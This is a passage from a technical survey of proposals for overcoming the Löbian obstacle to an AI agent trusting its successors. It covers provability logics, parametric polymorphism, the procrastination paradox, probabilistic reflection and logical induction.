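In general, an agent that uses PA+n crosses exactly when the troll tests an earlier theory in the sequence. But Demski intends the troll to adapt to the agent. When a reader pointed out that the argument depends on details of the agent's program, such as its default action, Demski replied that one can change the troll to match, since its rule is to punish crossing for a dumb reason. For an agent that reasons in PA+1, a dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA+1. Adding Con(PA+1) only changes which theory the troll has to test.

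## Proposals that keep proof but change what trust requires

An agent that uses PA+Con(PA) can trust an agent that uses PA, but not one that uses PA+Con(PA) itself. Each further consistency axiom lets an agent trust the previous theory but still not its own. Other researchers kept the demand for proof but changed what counts as permission to act, how the theories of successive agents refer to one another, or how far into the future a goal extends. A few logicians looked for theories and logics in which Löb's argument fails.

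### Acting on a proof that a proof exists

Suppose an agent using PA builds an assistant that searches for PA proofs, and the assistant reports that it has proved a lemma φ. The agent can verify that the assistant works correctly, so it can prove □φ, but it can't infer φ from □φ. It has to get the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that the same problem can arise in the agent's own reasoning, since it may have a short proof of □φ while the shortest proof of φ is astronomically long.

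Weaver's simplest remedy is to relax the rule for acting. The agent does *a* if PA proves any one of

safe(*a*), □safe(*a*), □□safe(*a*), …

Suppose PA proves φ → safe(*a*) and the assistant announces φ. By condition 1, PA proves □(φ → safe(*a*)). Together with □φ, this gives □safe(*a*), so the agent may act without looking at the assistant's proof.

The relaxed rule is as safe as the old one. If PA proves □□safe(*a*), then that sentence is true because PA is sound, so PA proves □safe(*a*). By the same reasoning, PA also proves safe(*a*). An agent using the old rule could therefore, given enough time, justify every action that the relaxed rule permits.

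The difficulty arises when the agent doesn't know the number of boxes. Suppose the assistant also announces any φ for which it has proved □ⁿφ for some n, but displays only φ. The agent can then prove that some such n exists without being able to prove □ⁿφ for any particular n, so the rule does not permit it to act. If the assistant also displays n, the agent can act. When Weaver presented the idea at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky both reacted that the agent still seemed to distrust a prover that reasons exactly as it does.

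### The thesis advisors

Fallenstein came to think that this distrust is correct, and explained why with a parable. A young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. You ask for the proof, and she says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, who uses the same standards of proof. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, who heard it from his. In this world history has no beginning, so the chain of advisors goes back forever. Each of them has carefully established that the previous one reasons soundly and accepts the theorem, but nobody has ever proved it.

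Weaver's number rules this out. A prover that learns φ from a display showing φ and 1584 can announce φ only with a number of at least 1585. The number falls at every step back, so within 1585 steps one reaches a prover that proved φ itself. Every prover here uses PA and only the number changes, whereas in the finite tower of theories described earlier, the axioms had to get weaker along the chain to achieve this.

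One objection is that real history had a beginning, so nobody will ever meet such a chain. Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to raise it, and to complain that infinite worlds cause other trouble, such as utilities that don't converge. Fallenstein answered that ordinary mathematics can describe infinite worlds. A principle of trust that let a reasoner accept the advisors' theorem in such a world would also let the reasoner accept it when the theorem is 0 = 1, and one could turn the story into a formal contradiction. That is a good reason for a logical principle to handle infinite chains correctly, but it doesn't show that such a chain would ever harm an agent in a finite world.

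### The procrastination paradox

A chain of trust can also extend into the future, as with the agent that leaves the button for its later self to press. A slightly more general version shows how much trust is enough to cause the problem. Suppose there are infinitely many agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and agent n searches for proofs in a theory Tₙ. Let P(n) be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves P(n).

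Tₙ can reason about the next agent as follows:

1. Either agent n+1 presses the button, or Tₙ₊₁ proves P(n+1).
2. If agent n+1 presses it, P(n) is true.
3. If Tₙ₊₁ proves P(n+1), and its theorems are true, then some agent after n+1 presses the button, so P(n) is true again.

If Tₙ can prove that the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true, it proves P(n), and agent n does not press the button. If this holds for every n, nobody presses the button and every P(n) is false. Giving each agent different axioms therefore does not avoid the paradox if each theory can still prove that the next one's theorems are true.

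The sentence P(n) has the form "there is an agent m for which no proof of P(m) exists", which makes it Σ2. So the argument also proves, for extensions of PA, Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem that no program can list an infinite sequence of theories with this much trust.

The procrastination paradox can arise even without proofs in first-order logic. The Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces it with oracles that answer questions about the behaviour of randomised programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Such an oracle can consistently report that the button will certainly be pressed at some point, even though no agent ever presses it.

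Readers of that post disagreed about how much this matters. One described the fault as a chain of inductive steps with no base case, and noted that it disappears in any finite universe. Another found the problem hard to take seriously because so many ways of reasoning break down when an agent can wait forever. The reply was that even in an infinite world, a person sees immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, and a formal account of good reasoning should capture that.

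One way to avoid the problem is to restrict the goal so that a press is worth less the later it comes. Proving that somebody will eventually press the button is then not enough to justify leaving it to a successor, because the delay makes the press less valuable. This restriction seems mild for most purposes, though it excludes an agent that doesn't care when the button is pressed.

### Theories that descend forever

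Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an endless line of successors without this restriction. They used a sequence of theories that others came to call Herreshoff's waterfall. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a ZFC proof of ⊥. One way to write the idea is to let Tₙ be PA plus all the sentences

ψ(n) → ∀x (□ₜφ(x) → φ(x)), where t stands for Tₙ₊₁.

Each theory refers to the next, so the definition has no obvious starting point. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* records a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition, which makes the definition rigorous.

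If ZFC is consistent, as it presumably is, then for any particular n, PA can prove by calculation that n does not code a contradiction in ZFC. An agent using Tₙ can therefore drop the condition ψ(n) and trust everything Tₙ₊₁ proves. An agent using T₀ can approve one using T₁, which can approve one using T₂, and so on indefinitely.

The theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they are unsound. Each trusts the next completely, so by the previous argument each proves its P(n), and all these sentences are false. Agents using these theories would never press the button. According to Łełyk and Walsh, the logician Albert Visser had used a similar trick, and his theories also prove false Σ1 sentences.

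Paul Christiano and Fallenstein repaired the construction by asking for less. In their version

Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)).

Tₙ again verifies ψ(n), so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. It is less obvious that T₀ itself is consistent. The proof makes an unexpected use of the possibility that ZFC is not:

1. Work in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a contradiction in ZFC.
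2. Then ψ(n) is false and PA can refute it, so the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing. Tₙ is equivalent to PA, Tₙ₋₁ to PA+1, and so on up to T₀, which is equivalent to PA+n.
3. ZFC proves that PA+n is consistent. So ZFC has proved that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.
4. Now suppose T₀ were really inconsistent. ZFC would prove this, since it is a true Σ1 sentence, and by step 3 it would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.

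So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. T₁ is consistent too, because otherwise T₀ would prove both Con(T₁) and its negation, and the same argument applies to every later theory. Each added axiom is therefore true, and every Tₙ is sound.

Each successor still loses some strength, since Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) and Tₙ₊₁ does not. But the losses are small. Logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, and no sequence of ordinals can keep decreasing forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same strength by that measure.

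The repair limits the range of goals, since trust based on consistency covers only Π1 goals. Fallenstein and Soares extend the approach to an agent that maximises a sum of rewards, provided that later rewards count for less and the sum has an upper limit. The claim that a plan is at least as good as the default then means that, for any two time horizons, the plan's reward up to the first, plus the most that later steps could add, is at least the default's reward up to the second. If the expected rewards are computable, a finite calculation can check each pair of horizons, so the claim is Π1.

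The condition ψ(n) also can't simply be dropped, because the theories would all be inconsistent if PA could prove in general that every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). To see why, let S be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent". If PA proved S, each Tₙ would prove that Tₙ₊₁ is both inconsistent and consistent, so each Tₙ would be inconsistent and S would be true. PA could carry out this argument, so it would prove □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it would prove S. Since PA is sound, S would then be true. So each agent can trust its immediate successor, but PA cannot prove that this trust continues through all later successors. In the waterfall and in Fallenstein's version, PA can't rule out that the trust stops at the first contradiction in ZFC.

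Some sequences that a program can list go slightly further than Fallenstein's. Łełyk and Walsh cite an endless sequence in which each theory proves that the next one's Σ1 theorems are true. This would cover a goal such as "somebody eventually presses the button" when each agent acts within a fixed time, but the barrier at Σ2 remains. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether sequences that no program can list might get past it. In December 2025 Łełyk and Walsh showed that the answer depends on how one encodes a sequence of theories in arithmetic. Under one encoding such a sequence exists with a definition that is only Π1, while another encoding rules out any sequence with a Σ2 definition. This result offers little help in building successors, since a parent has to compute the axioms it hands on.

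### Trust for an unspecified number of steps

Fallenstein's other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. The name comes from programming, where it describes code that works for any type of data without knowing which. The theory, here called K, adds to PA a new constant κ that stands for some natural number, without specifying which one. For every formula φ(κ), K also has the axiom

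κ > 0 → (□_K φ(κ) → φ(κ−1)).

So K trusts its own theorems only after lowering κ by one. When φ is ⊥, the axiom becomes κ > 0 → Con(K). K does not prove Con(K), because it does not prove κ > 0.

One can show by induction that K's theorems are true whichever number κ stands for. The new axioms are trivially true when κ = 0, so everything K proves is true in that case. Now suppose everything K proves is true for κ = k. Then the new axioms are true for κ = k+1, since they require only that K's theorems be true for κ = k. So everything K proves is true for κ = k+1 as well.

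Suppose an agent acts only if K proves that nothing bad will happen during the next κ steps. It wants to spend one step switching on a successor with the same theory and rule.

1. The successor will act only if K proves that its action is safe for κ steps.
2. If κ > 0, the parent can infer that the action is safe for κ−1 steps.
3. If the step spent switching on the successor is also safe, that makes κ safe steps in all.
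4. If κ = 0, there are no steps to worry about.

The parent can therefore approve the successor, and the successor can approve its own successor in the same way, without any agent's axioms getting weaker. Since K's theorems hold for every value of κ, the approved action is safe for any number of steps.

In the comments on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a LessWrong post proposing an extension, a reader explains that such agents think they might be inconsistent after step κ but accept this because their goal doesn't cover anything later. We can see from outside that κ could be any number, but the agent treats it as fixed and plans only that far. A goal also has to divide into time steps, as "nothing bad happens" does. "Somebody eventually presses the button" doesn't, because there is no step at which we could see that it had failed.

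The post tried to let κ stand for an infinite ordinal, so that an agent could prove that its line of successors is infinite. Its author later found an error in the proof, which has to replace an ordinal with its immediate predecessor, even though limit ordinals such as ω have none. For a related version that is open to the procrastination paradox, the author suggested accepting only goals whose failure would always appear within some finite stretch of history. That restriction excludes the button again and comes close to requiring a Π1 goal.

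### Warrants instead of proofs

Weaver did not think counting boxes was enough either. Suppose PA proves φ ∨ □φ, where φ says that an action is safe. The action is safe in either case, but the agent has not proved φ itself or φ preceded by any number of boxes. Ignoring the boxes altogether would be worse. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, PA proves ⊥", and deleting "PA proves" from both halves leaves Con(PA) → ⊥, which is false.

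His solution adds a new symbol, written J here, where Jφ means that φ is assertible: somebody could give a perfect justification for it, though not necessarily a proof in any fixed theory. The main principles are

- φ → Jφ,
- J(φ → ψ) → (Jφ → Jψ),
- J(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ Jφ ∨ Jψ,
- J∀n φ(n) ↔ ∀n Jφ(n).

Weaver does not adopt the principle Jφ → φ. For sentences containing J, Weaver also gives up the law of excluded middle, that every sentence is either true or false.

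These omissions keep self-reference from making the theory inconsistent. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬JL. L implies ¬JL, but by the first principle it also implies JL, so L is refutable. The argument stops at ¬L because the theory lacks JL → L. Adding that principle would let one continue from ¬L to ¬JL, which is equivalent to L, and the theory would be inconsistent.

Weaver then adds one more axiom, that all the other axioms are assertible. The resulting theory, PAⱼ, proves that each of its theorems is assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because PAⱼ cannot pass from Jφ to φ. The agent can still use these results, because Weaver changes the rule for acting so that Jφ permits whatever φ permits. If PA is sound, PAⱼ never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, even with any number of J's in front. Consistency of the starting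 theory would not be enough, because starting from PA+¬Con(PA), one can prove J⊥, and the rule would then permit anything.

Both gaps now close. From φ ∨ □φ the agent gets Jφ ∨ Jφ, and so Jφ. From ∀n □φ(n) it gets ∀n Jφ(n), and so J∀n φ(n). The last step lets an agent with Weaver's rule act on Goodstein's theorem even though PA doesn't prove it, because PA proves that, for every m, it can prove the Goodstein sequence from m reaches 0.

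So far the other machine has only proved theorems, and the agent has made the decisions. Weaver says that letting a second agent act is much harder, since the first must endorse in advance every judgement the second might make. One option is to forbid the second agent to act. The other is to give all the agents the same theory, with an infinite list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … and an axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. Agent i may do *b* if it proves that *b* leads to J…JG, with κᵢ copies of J before the goal G. If agent 2 acts, it has proved that its action leads to G preceded by κ₂ copies of J. Agent 1 knows that this theorem is assertible, which adds one more J and gives the κ₁ copies it needs.

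Weaver concedes that this is a nonstandard solution and doubts that a standard one exists. Any finite number of the new axioms is harmless, since κ₁ could be a very large number. Taken together, though, they require natural numbers that decrease forever. Weaver assumes that the results about PAⱼ carry over to the enlarged theory, but they cannot all do so:

1. The enlarged theory proves κ₁ ≥ 0, κ₁ ≥ 1, κ₁ ≥ 2 and so on, and it can prove that it proves all of these.
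2. Everything it proves is supposed to be assertible, so it gets ∀n J(κ₁ ≥ n), and hence J∀n(κ₁ ≥ n).
3. No number is at least as large as every number, so J⊥ follows.
4. Since ⊥ implies everything, J⊥ gives κ₁ copies of J before any goal at all.

Agent 1 could then justify any action. Dropping the assertion that all the axioms about the κᵢ are assertible would avoid this, but agent 1 relied on that assertion to trust agent 2's proofs. Weaver's rule works for a theorem-proving assistant, but the version for successors needs a different construction.

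### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic. The logician Dan Willard studied theories with slightly too little for it to apply. As described in an earlier section, adding to PA an axiom that states the resulting theory's own consistency makes the theory inconsistent. Willard added the same kind of axiom to theories much weaker than PA, and some of them remained consistent.

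These theories give up the claim that certain operations always have a result. Willard replaces addition and multiplication with operations that don't produce large numbers, such as subtraction and division. The theory can still express that 6 is the product of 2 and 3, by saying that 6 divided by 3 is exactly 2, but it need not prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Condition 2 relies on joining two proofs into a longer one, whose code is roughly the product of their codes. A theory that can't prove that such large numbers exist can't prove that the longer proof exists, so the usual derivation of Gödel's theorem fails.

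How much arithmetic a theory must give up depends on the kind of proof it is reasoning about. Some theories that keep the totality of addition can prove that no contradiction can be derived from their axioms by semantic tableaux, a method of proof without the step from A and A → B to B. To prove the same about ordinary proofs, Willard's theories also give up the axiom that every number has a successor. Some of them still prove all of PA's Π1 theorems, suitably reworded.

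An agent would gain less from this than it seems. PA+1 uses PA's consistency to prove that PA's Π1 theorems are true, but that argument also builds long proofs out of shorter ones, so a theory of Willard's kind can't simply repeat it. A parent using such a theory could be certain that a child with the same theory will never prove ⊥, but still be unable to conclude that the child's theorems are true. The parent might also be unable to prove that every moment has a next one, which would make planning awkward.

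Artemov keeps all of PA but redefines consistency as a series of sentences, one for each number, and PA can prove that it proves them all. The reasoning is older than his proposal. Weaver cites it from a 1962 paper by Feferman and uses it instead to answer a question from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who had asked whether a theory could prove ∀n φ(n) whenever it proves ∀n □φ(n), where □ means provability in that theory. No consistent theory containing PA has this property, because applying it to this series would let the theory prove its own consistency as a single sentence.

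One objection to Artemov's reading is that the same argument works in every theory that extends PA. PA+¬Con(PA), for example, proves each member of its own series, so on Artemov's definition it has proved its consistency. That is at least strange, because it also proves that it is inconsistent. A defender can answer that the theory is in fact consistent, that every member of the series is true, and that the problem is the theory's false axiom. Whichever side is right about what counts as proving consistency, the series doesn't help a parent agent. Each member covers only one proof, and a parent that already has that proof can check it directly.

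### Giving up introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) starts from the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. In what follows, Bφ means "the agent believes φ". The most common logic of belief includes necessitation (the agent believes every theorem), consistency of belief (¬B⊥), and the analogues of conditions 2 and 3. The analogue of condition 3, Bφ → BBφ, is called positive introspection. Once the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for B and these principles are inconsistent. By necessitation the agent believes that its beliefs are consistent, so it believes ⊥, just as a theory that proves its own consistency proves ⊥. This contradicts ¬B⊥.

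The usual logics of knowledge have the same problem because they contain Kφ → φ ("what the agent knows is true") for every φ. Ahrenbach argues that banning self-reference doesn't solve it, because people understand self-referential sentences, and game theory relies on a similar construction when it defines common knowledge as "φ, and everybody knows this sentence".

He keeps the principles that knowledge is true and belief is consistent, but drops positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. He replaces it with a weaker principle that if the agent believes φ, it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. He also gives a second, weaker version, in which an agent that believes φ doesn't *know* that it fails to know φ. He gives a small diagram of worlds in which the belief version of Löb's theorem fails, so these principles do not imply it.

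This works for belief but not for knowledge, where a contradiction remains even without introspection. Take a sentence λ equivalent to ¬Kλ, "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew λ, then λ would be true, and so the agent would not know it. This proves ¬Kλ, and therefore λ. By necessitation the agent then knows λ, which contradicts ¬Kλ. The argument goes back to Richard Montague. It uses only necessitation, self-reference and the principle that whatever is known is true, all of which Ahrenbach keeps.

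His soundness proof uses diagrams in which every world sees itself. In such a diagram, no sentence can be equivalent at every world to the claim that it is not known. So the proof covers the logic only without the self-referential sentences that motivated it. *Montague's Paradox without Necessitation* (2016) makes the related point that a soundness proof for the standard logics of this kind is only as good as its premises.

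Even the belief half is hard to use for an agent that acts on proofs. People can believe something without believing that they believe it, so a logic of belief can drop the principle that rules this out. For PA, the corresponding principle is condition 3, which is a theorem, and a theory can avoid it only by giving up some of the arithmetic used to prove it, as Willard's theories do. Ahrenbach presents his logics as a model of people dealing with an uncertain world. He leaves open whether agents built on them would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where FairBot relied on Löb's theorem, which his logics avoid.

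## The view that proof is the wrong standard for trust

People rely on their own reasoning, and on colleagues who reason the same way, without first proving that either is sound. The proposals in the previous section mostly kept the requirement that an agent have a proof before acting, and changed the theories or the goals. Another option is to drop that requirement. On this view, Löb's theorem is correct, but it limits only agents designed to do nothing without a proof.

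### Soundness as a belief about the world

Morgan Rogers argues for this view in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post. A formal language consists of symbols and rules for manipulating them, but it doesn't determine what the symbols stand for. To use its conclusions, an agent also needs a semantic map, which links formulas to things in its surroundings. The agent reasons soundly if its rules never lead from formulas that are true under the map to a false one. Soundness therefore depends on the map as well as the rules, and no proof inside the language can guarantee it.

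One of the post's examples is a chess-playing agent that doesn't know about castling. It will reach false conclusions about some games, even though its logic may be much simpler than PA and Löb's theorem has nothing to do with its problem. Rogers regards the Löbian obstacle as a roundabout version of Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone cannot justify our expectations about the world. Any agent that acts on its reasoning must already believe that the reasoning is sound. This "metalogical" belief covers every proof in the agent's language, whoever found it, so a parent can rely on its successor's proofs for the same reason it relies on its own. The agent holds this belief with less than certainty and tests it against experience. If a conclusion turns out false, the agent can change its logic, its map or its confidence.

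Rogers accepts that this belief has to stay outside the agent's logic, because adding it to the axioms would make them inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Rogers even argues that the logic cannot state the belief, because the semantic map does not let formulas describe the map itself.

That is right about truth in general, since Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth predicate. But the parent in the earlier sections doesn't need a truth predicate. For each action b it needs □(b → G) → (b → G), and PA can state each of these sentences. The chess example also differs from the parent's situation, because the chess player has a wrong description of the game, whereas the parent has a correct description of everything relevant and still can't prove the implication. More experience of the world would not help it do so.

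### What the enlarged reasoner believes about itself

The first reply to the post raises the main difficulty. Let L be the agent's logic, and let L′ be L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L, but it can't trust agents that use L′, including itself.

A commenter pointed out that the agent can safely add the belief "L is sound", but this moves it only one step up the tower of theories, because the belief doesn't cover the new theory. Adding "L together with this very belief is sound" would cover the agent's own theory, but it makes that theory inconsistent, like the earlier theory that had its own consistency as an axiom.

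Rogers answered that the parent doesn't need the successor to believe anything about soundness. The successor only has to produce valid proofs in L, and the parent's metalogical belief covers those. This works for an assistant that just proves theorems, which is also where Weaver's criterion worked. It fails when the successor has to decide whether to build an agent of its own. The commenter described the problem as a dilemma:

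- If the parent can act on L′ and the successor only on L, the successor is more limited than the parent, and the line of successors eventually ends.
- If both can act only on L, the parent has no proof in L that building the successor is safe, so it can't build it.

Rogers objected that any definition of trust under which an agent fails to trust itself must be a bad one. The commenter replied that trusting an agent means relying on it for important tasks, and that if a design can't rely on its own copy, the design is at fault.

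The commenter also asked repeatedly what the agent does with its metalogical belief, since the post says its reasoning stays the same. One possible answer is to build the trust into the agent's rules for acting. Suppose an agent may do whatever it can prove safe in PA, and may also switch on any program that follows these same two rules and has the same goal. If the goal is that some bad event never happens, and switching on such a program is harmless in itself, the agent's designer can use the soundness of PA to prove that the rules are safe, though the agent never proves this itself.

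The rule has two drawbacks. If the goal is for somebody to press a button eventually, the agents can keep passing the task on forever. The rule also applies only to programs of the same kind as the agent, so the agent can't use it to judge a successor with a better design, the case that made the problem interesting.

The commenter did accept a related response as legitimate, which is that an agent could use logic as a tool while something else, such as learned habits, decides when to rely on it. But the obstacle came from trying to describe that deciding part precisely, and this response does not describe it.

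### Uncertainty and self-certification

A common objection is that real reasoners sometimes make mistakes, so an agent shouldn't require certainty about its successor, and 99.9% confidence would be enough. This is a good reason to look for a probabilistic standard, but uncertainty alone doesn't prevent Löbian arguments.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, considers this suggestion for the choice between five and ten dollars. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces that choice can still go wrong within the 95%. An agent could also allow for a cosmic ray hitting its circuits and making it take the action it normally avoids. This would give it a definite expectation about that action, but only for cases in which it is malfunctioning. If it avoids the action because malfunctioning agents do badly, it has learned nothing about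 whether the action is good.

Probabilities can produce paradoxes too. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) studies reasoners that assign probabilities to sentences about those same probabilities. Suppose that whenever such a reasoner is certain of a sentence, it is also certain that it is certain. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "I am not certain of λ".

1. Suppose the reasoner is certain of λ. Then it is certain that it is certain of λ, which means it is certain of ¬λ. It can't be certain of both.
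2. So it is not certain of λ, which proves λ.
3. The reasoner is certain of whatever it can prove, so it is certain of λ, which contradicts step 2.

The assumption about certainty is the probabilistic version of condition 3, that □φ implies □□φ. A probabilistic reasoner that can refer to itself therefore has to be a little unsure about its own probabilities.

Another objection is that no program can certify itself, so there is no point in asking one to. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) uses Löb's theorem to conclude that unrestricted self-verification is impossible for a formal system. But as the commenter on Rogers's post pointed out, the theorem prevents an agent from trusting proofs before it has seen them, not from accepting a proof it can inspect or trusting a future self whose reasoning it can simulate.

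The parent mainly wanted to give its successor's future conclusions the same weight as its own, and it could seek that without requiring proof.

### Probabilities that are almost right about themselves

The first detailed attempt was *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a paper by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász that came out of a week-long MIRI workshop. It shows that, although Tarski's theorem prevents a language from containing a predicate that is exactly right about which of its sentences are true, the language can contain a probability function that is almost exactly right about itself. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes this result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

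Let P(φ) be the probability of φ. The function is coherent if it gives every tautology probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, and satisfies

P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

Readers of *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a LessWrong post on the draft, noticed that P must also be required to give equivalent sentences equal probabilities. A coherent P then behaves like a weighting of models, where P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true.

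Now add a symbol to the language that stands for P, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. The obvious demand is that P should know its own values:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent P satisfies this for all sentences φ and all rational numbers a and b. Take a sentence G equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1. If P(G) < 1, then P assigns probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) < 1, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then P assigns probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) < 1, and the other direction gives P(G) < 1, which is again a contradiction.

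The paper keeps only one direction, which is called the reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, his announcement of the result, with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P gave the sentence more than 30%, P would also give probability 1 to that fact, and so probability 0 to the sentence. If P gave it less than 30%, P would by the same reasoning give it probability 1. Both cases are contradictory, so P gives it exactly 30%. But P gives probability 1 only to the claim that this value lies between, say, 0.2999 and 0.30001, and about 30% to the claim that it is slightly under 30%.

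The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed-point theorem. Start with a consistent background theory T, such as ZFC.

1. Consider all coherent functions on the enlarged language that give T's axioms probability 1. They form a non-empty set that is convex (any weighted average of two members is a member) and compact (roughly, closed and bounded).
2. Given any function P′ in this set, list all the true statements of the form "P′(φ) is between a and b". Let f(P′) be the set of functions that give every statement on this list probability 1, reading its symbol for the probability function as the new symbol in the language.
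3. Each f(P′) is convex. It is also non-empty, because we can take a model of T and let the new symbol stand for P′.
4. If P′ changes only very slightly, a value strictly between a and b stays between them. So f behaves well under limits, in the sense that the theorem requires.
5. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some P belongs to f(P). This P gives probability 1 to every correct statement about its own values that puts them strictly between two bounds.

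Step 4 shows why the inequalities are strict. A statement that P(φ) is *exactly* 0.3 can become false after an arbitrarily small change, so the argument wouldn't cover it. Christiano was happy to accept this limitation and compared it to writing software, where he never relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

### Where probabilistic reflection stops

The proof shows that P exists without giving a way to compute it. Yudkowsky pointed this out and wrote that resolving the Löbian obstacle would still require a computable version of the result and a worked example of an agent that modifies itself.

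There is also a problem that looks very much like the original one. P satisfies the reflection principle, but it can't believe that it does. An Alignment Forum post, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, proves that P must give probability 0 to the statement R, which says that P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence. The sentence G from above, equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1, is enough to show this:

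1. Assume R. If P(G) were below 1, P would be certain of that, hence certain of G, and P(G) would be 1. So R implies that P(G) = 1.
2. Suppose P gives R some positive probability. Then it also gives positive probability to P(⌜G⌝) = 1.
3. If P(G) were really below 1, the reflection principle would make P certain of that, leaving no probability for P(⌜G⌝) = 1. So P(G) really is 1.
4. P is therefore certain of G, which says that P(⌜G⌝) < 1. This contradicts step 2.

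The post was meant to build a reasoner that gave its own reflection principle nonzero probability, and then strengthen the reasoner by repeatedly conditioning on the principle. The result rules this out. A commenter showed that weaker versions of the principle, with a small margin of error, hold for each sentence separately, but thought Christiano had a proof that P cannot be certain of them for all sentences at once if the margin is small enough. Christiano replied that his argument might rule out only something slightly stronger.

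Having such a P doesn't make an agent choose well either. A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement gave an example. Let G now be equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.1, so that P(G) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, and option B pays 5. Option A is worth 9 on average. But if the agent gives probability 0 to choosing A, the reflection principle doesn't constrain what it believes conditional on choosing A. It can consistently believe that G would probably be true if it chose A, and so it chooses B. This is the five-and-ten problem with probabilities instead of spurious proofs.

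### A market in sentences

Logical induction, which five MIRI researchers introduced in 2016, is computable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a short account of it. The reasoner's probabilities are prices in a market. A share in φ is worth a dollar if φ is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Every day a theorem prover for some theory, such as PA, outputs more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares. A trader is any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

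This condition implies that the reasoner comes to trust PA for any length of proof one can specify. Take any computable function f, however fast it grows, and consider the sentence "no PA proof of ⊥ has f(n) or fewer symbols". If the reasoner kept pricing such sentences too low, a trader could keep buying them and collect each time one was confirmed. *Logical Induction* (2016) shows that the price on day n therefore approaches a dollar as n grows, even if checking the sentence directly would take far longer than n days.

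A logical inductor for PA never becomes certain of Con(PA). PA can neither prove nor disprove Con(PA), and the inductor's probability for such a sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Conditioning the inductor on Con(PA) gives a logical inductor for PA+Con(PA), which remains uncertain about Con(PA+Con(PA)). There is still a sequence of ever stronger theories, but the reasoner's everyday trust in PA doesn't depend on which of them it uses.

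Sentences about the reasoner's own probabilities don't cause contradictions. For the sentence "on day n, my probability for this sentence is below 80%", the reasoner's probability on day n approaches 80%, getting so close that no trader betting at those odds can profit from guessing which side of 80% it will fall on.

### What the self-trust theorem says

The soundness schema says that if PA ever proves φ, then φ is true. A probabilistic version would say that if I will later give φ a probability above p, then I should give it at least p now:

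P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

Garrabrant and colleagues explain that this is not quite what one should want. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ will be below p". Once the reasoner learns that its later probability will be above p, it can conclude that φ is false and should give it a probability near 0. The present self does better than its later self here because it has exact information about what the later self will believe.

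The theorem therefore blurs that information. Let I be a number that depends on the later probability of φ. It is 0 if the later probability is at most p, 1 if it is above p + δ, and in between it rises in a straight line. Write E_n for the reasoner's expectation on day n, and let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

E_n(1(φ) · I) ≳ p · E_n(I),

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by E_n(I) gives roughly the version above. So if the reasoner learns that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it should already consider φ about 95% likely, even if φ seems improbable to it today.

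| | Soundness schema for PA | Self-trust theorem |
|---|---|---|
| The later reasoner has | a proof of φ | a probability for φ above p |
| The earlier reasoner concludes | φ is true | φ has a probability of at least about p |
| Time | a proof found at any time | beliefs on one specified later day |
| Scope | every sentence | sequences of sentences that a program can list efficiently, in the long run |
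| Status | PA can't prove it for sentences it hasn't already proved | a proved fact about the reasoner's probabilities |

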